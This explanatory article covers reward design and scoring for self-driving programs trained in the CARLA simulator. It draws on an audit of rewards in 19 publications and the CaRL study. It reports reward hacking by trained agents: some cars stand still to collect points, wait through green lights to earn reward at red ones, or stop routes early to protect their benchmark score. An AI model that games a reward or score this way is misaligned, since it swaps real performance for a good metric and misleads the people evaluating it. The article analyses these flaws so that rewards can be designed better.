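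A program can also still gain from stopping early if it keeps track of its own collisions. CARLA expects the change to make the strategy useless, which is true for a program that picks its stopping distance in advance. Suppose a car hits an average of four pedestrians per route, at random. About one time in seven, it reaches the halfway point without hitting anyone. It then scores 50 if it stops, but only 43 on average if it finishes the route. Such a car is plausible in these tests, since four pedestrian collisions would give a factor of 0.06 in version 2.0, and TransFuser++ averaged 0.04 when it did not stop early. Tracking infractions brought no extra gain in version 2.0, because its product formula meant that past infractions reduced every later score in the same proportion.

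### Rewards that train driving programs

A leaderboard ranks finished programs, while reinforcement learning trains programs using a reward at every step. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applied eight checks to the rewards in 19 publications from 2017 to 2020. Failing any of the first four checks indicates a fault in the reward, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | Result |
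|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of for results? | Yes in 13 of 19 publications, arguably in 2 more |
| Do people rank runs in the same order as the reward? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| How much risk does the reward accept before parking scores higher? | All 9 accepted more than a drunk teenager's |
| Do trained programs exploit a loophole? | One known case, a racing car that stayed in the middle of the track |
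| Is an important attribute missing? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Do two attributes measure the same thing? | No count; collisions and repair costs are an example |
| Did the designers adjust the reward until a program did well? | Yes for all 8 publications whose authors described their process |
| Does the publication describe the task completely? | 1 of 10 did |

The second and third checks compare three runs: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it drives well but crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked. The auditors studied ten publications in detail, often writing to their authors for missing information, and could calculate the runs' scores for nine.

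The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator, for example, gives 1 point for every metre of progress. On a 1-kilometre route, the auditors score the successful run at 1,003 points, the crash at 501 and the parked car at 0. As they describe the reward, total damage deducts 0.00002 points, as much as 0.02 millimetres of progress adds. A different reading of the damage units would change that figure, but the runs would rank in the same order unless a crash lost more than about 500 points. Another reward gave up to 1 point for every tenth of a second at the right speed and deducted 1 point for a collision.

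These rewards still give a program a reason to avoid crashing, because a crash ends the run and the car loses everything it would have earned on the rest of the route. Designers may have missed the problem because the rewards rank safe driving above a crash and go wrong only when the alternative is not to drive. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, and the auditors say it should not have to meet real-world safety standards.

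Two rewards ranked the three runs correctly, so the auditors calculated how much risk a car would take to maximise each one. One reward was for driving about 20 metres across a junction. It deducts 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and adds 1 point for getting across. A successful crossing takes 4 seconds and scores 0.8. A crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit scores −1. Crossing and waiting have the same expected score if the chance of a crash is 16.5 per cent, which corresponds to one collision every 110 metres.

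The time limit has a large effect on this result. In the same publication, the limit was 60 seconds for junctions with a blocked view. Waiting then scores −3, and if the other figures stay the same, the acceptable chance of a crash rises to 35 per cent, even though a collision is no less harmful. A designer who lengthens the limit to give the program more time to practise also leads it to take more risks.

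The other reward came from a program that drives through crowds. Under it, one collision every 1.02 kilometres is acceptable, the strictest limit of the nine. (The appendix of *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* prints a crash score of −516 for it, but the published result follows from about −2,342, the score the reward gives at the assumed speed.) Even under this reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the auditors' estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 would be acceptable. The 2017 reward would need a collision penalty of roughly 2 million points to bring its acceptable crash rate down to that estimate.

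The auditors accept that such a penalty can teach the program never to move, because it crashes often early in training and standing still would then be the best it could do. They offer two remedies. The designer can start the program from a reasonably good way of driving, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the program improves. Either way, the designer records the true penalty for a collision separately from whatever helps the program learn.

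The first check matters for a similar reason. Rewarding a way of driving, known as reward shaping, often speeds up learning. Designers in the sample rewarded cars for steering straight, overtaking, or staying in the same lane. But a penalty for changing lanes can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some safe shaping methods provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied publications that used shaping separated the shaping from the true reward or mentioned such a guarantee.

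If designers adjust a reward's weights by trial and error until they produce good driving in one simulator, with one learning method and a short training time, the same weights may not produce good driving under other conditions. This adjustment also biases comparisons between learning methods, because the reward suits the method the designers used while adjusting it.

### Multiplying rewards instead of adding them

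*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) compared a summed reward with a multiplicative one. The summed reward, taken from an earlier driving program called Roach, adds up points for being close to the right speed, position and direction, as judged by hand-written rules. The multiplicative reward for each step is the percentage of the route completed in that step, multiplied by a factor below 1 for each minor violation, such as speeding. Any major infraction ends the run, and a collision or running a red light also subtracts 1 point.

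They trained programs with both rewards at two batch sizes. The batch size is the number of recorded driving steps used for each adjustment of the program. Large batches are useful because they let many copies of the simulator collect data at once. The table gives average driving scores over five training runs, using the formula from version 2.0 on routes of 1 to 2 kilometres.

| Reward | Batch size 256 | Batch size 1,024 |
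|---|---|---|
| Summed (Roach) | 34 | 2 |
| Multiplicative (CaRL) | 21 | 38 |

With the summed reward and large batches, the programs learned to stand still on many routes. They lost points for speed but kept collecting them for position and direction. Calculating the score for doing nothing, which is the second step of the audit, could have revealed this danger in advance. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger batches smooth out the random variation that would otherwise help a program abandon this behavior.

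The summed reward also had a loophole at traffic lights. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly. Some programs learned to wait through the green light and collect more points during the next red one, with no risk of a collision. Most stopped doing this with more training, but they still slowed down as they approached a green light, presumably to improve their chances of having to stop at the next red.

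The multiplicative reward closes this loophole because a car can collect at most 100 points for completion on any route, and a stationary car collects none. But a sum could have the same limit, and the two rewards also differ in other ways. Roach's reward depends on hand-written rules for the right speed and position, and it ends the run if the car strays 3.5 metres from a lane chosen in advance. The new reward has no such rules and follows the driving score much more closely. The experiment therefore shows that one complete design worked better than another at large batch sizes, but not how much of the difference comes from multiplying.

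The new reward multiplies its factors within each step and then adds up the steps. Speeding for 100 metres therefore reduces the points for those 100 metres only, whereas an infraction on the leaderboard reduces the score for the entire route. This also means the program does not need to track its total score.

Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward so that a finished route without infractions is the best possible run, as it is under the driving score. But all of these programs drive imperfectly, and two formulas with the same best run can still score every imperfect run differently. After hitting a pedestrian, for example, a car on the leaderboard can finish its route and keep half of its score, while the same car in training earns no further reward.

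By its published formula, the new reward also fails the test that compares crashing with staying parked. A parked car earns 0 points, while a car that crashes halfway earns 49. At the start of a route, driving off scores higher on average than staying parked, even if the chance of an immediate crash is 98 per cent. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the crash penalty small so that the program would not lose points for starting to drive while it was still learning.

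The resulting program nevertheless drove far more safely than Roach. After training on 300 million steps, it reached a driving score of 64, compared with 22 for Roach, and its pedestrian collision rate was 0.01, compared with 0.45. Part of this improvement comes from 30 times as much training data. The rest is possible because crashing forfeits the remaining points, which is enough to make a program drive carefully if it has to drive. It would not be enough for a car that can refuse a trip in heavy fog, because under this reward the car would almost never refuse.
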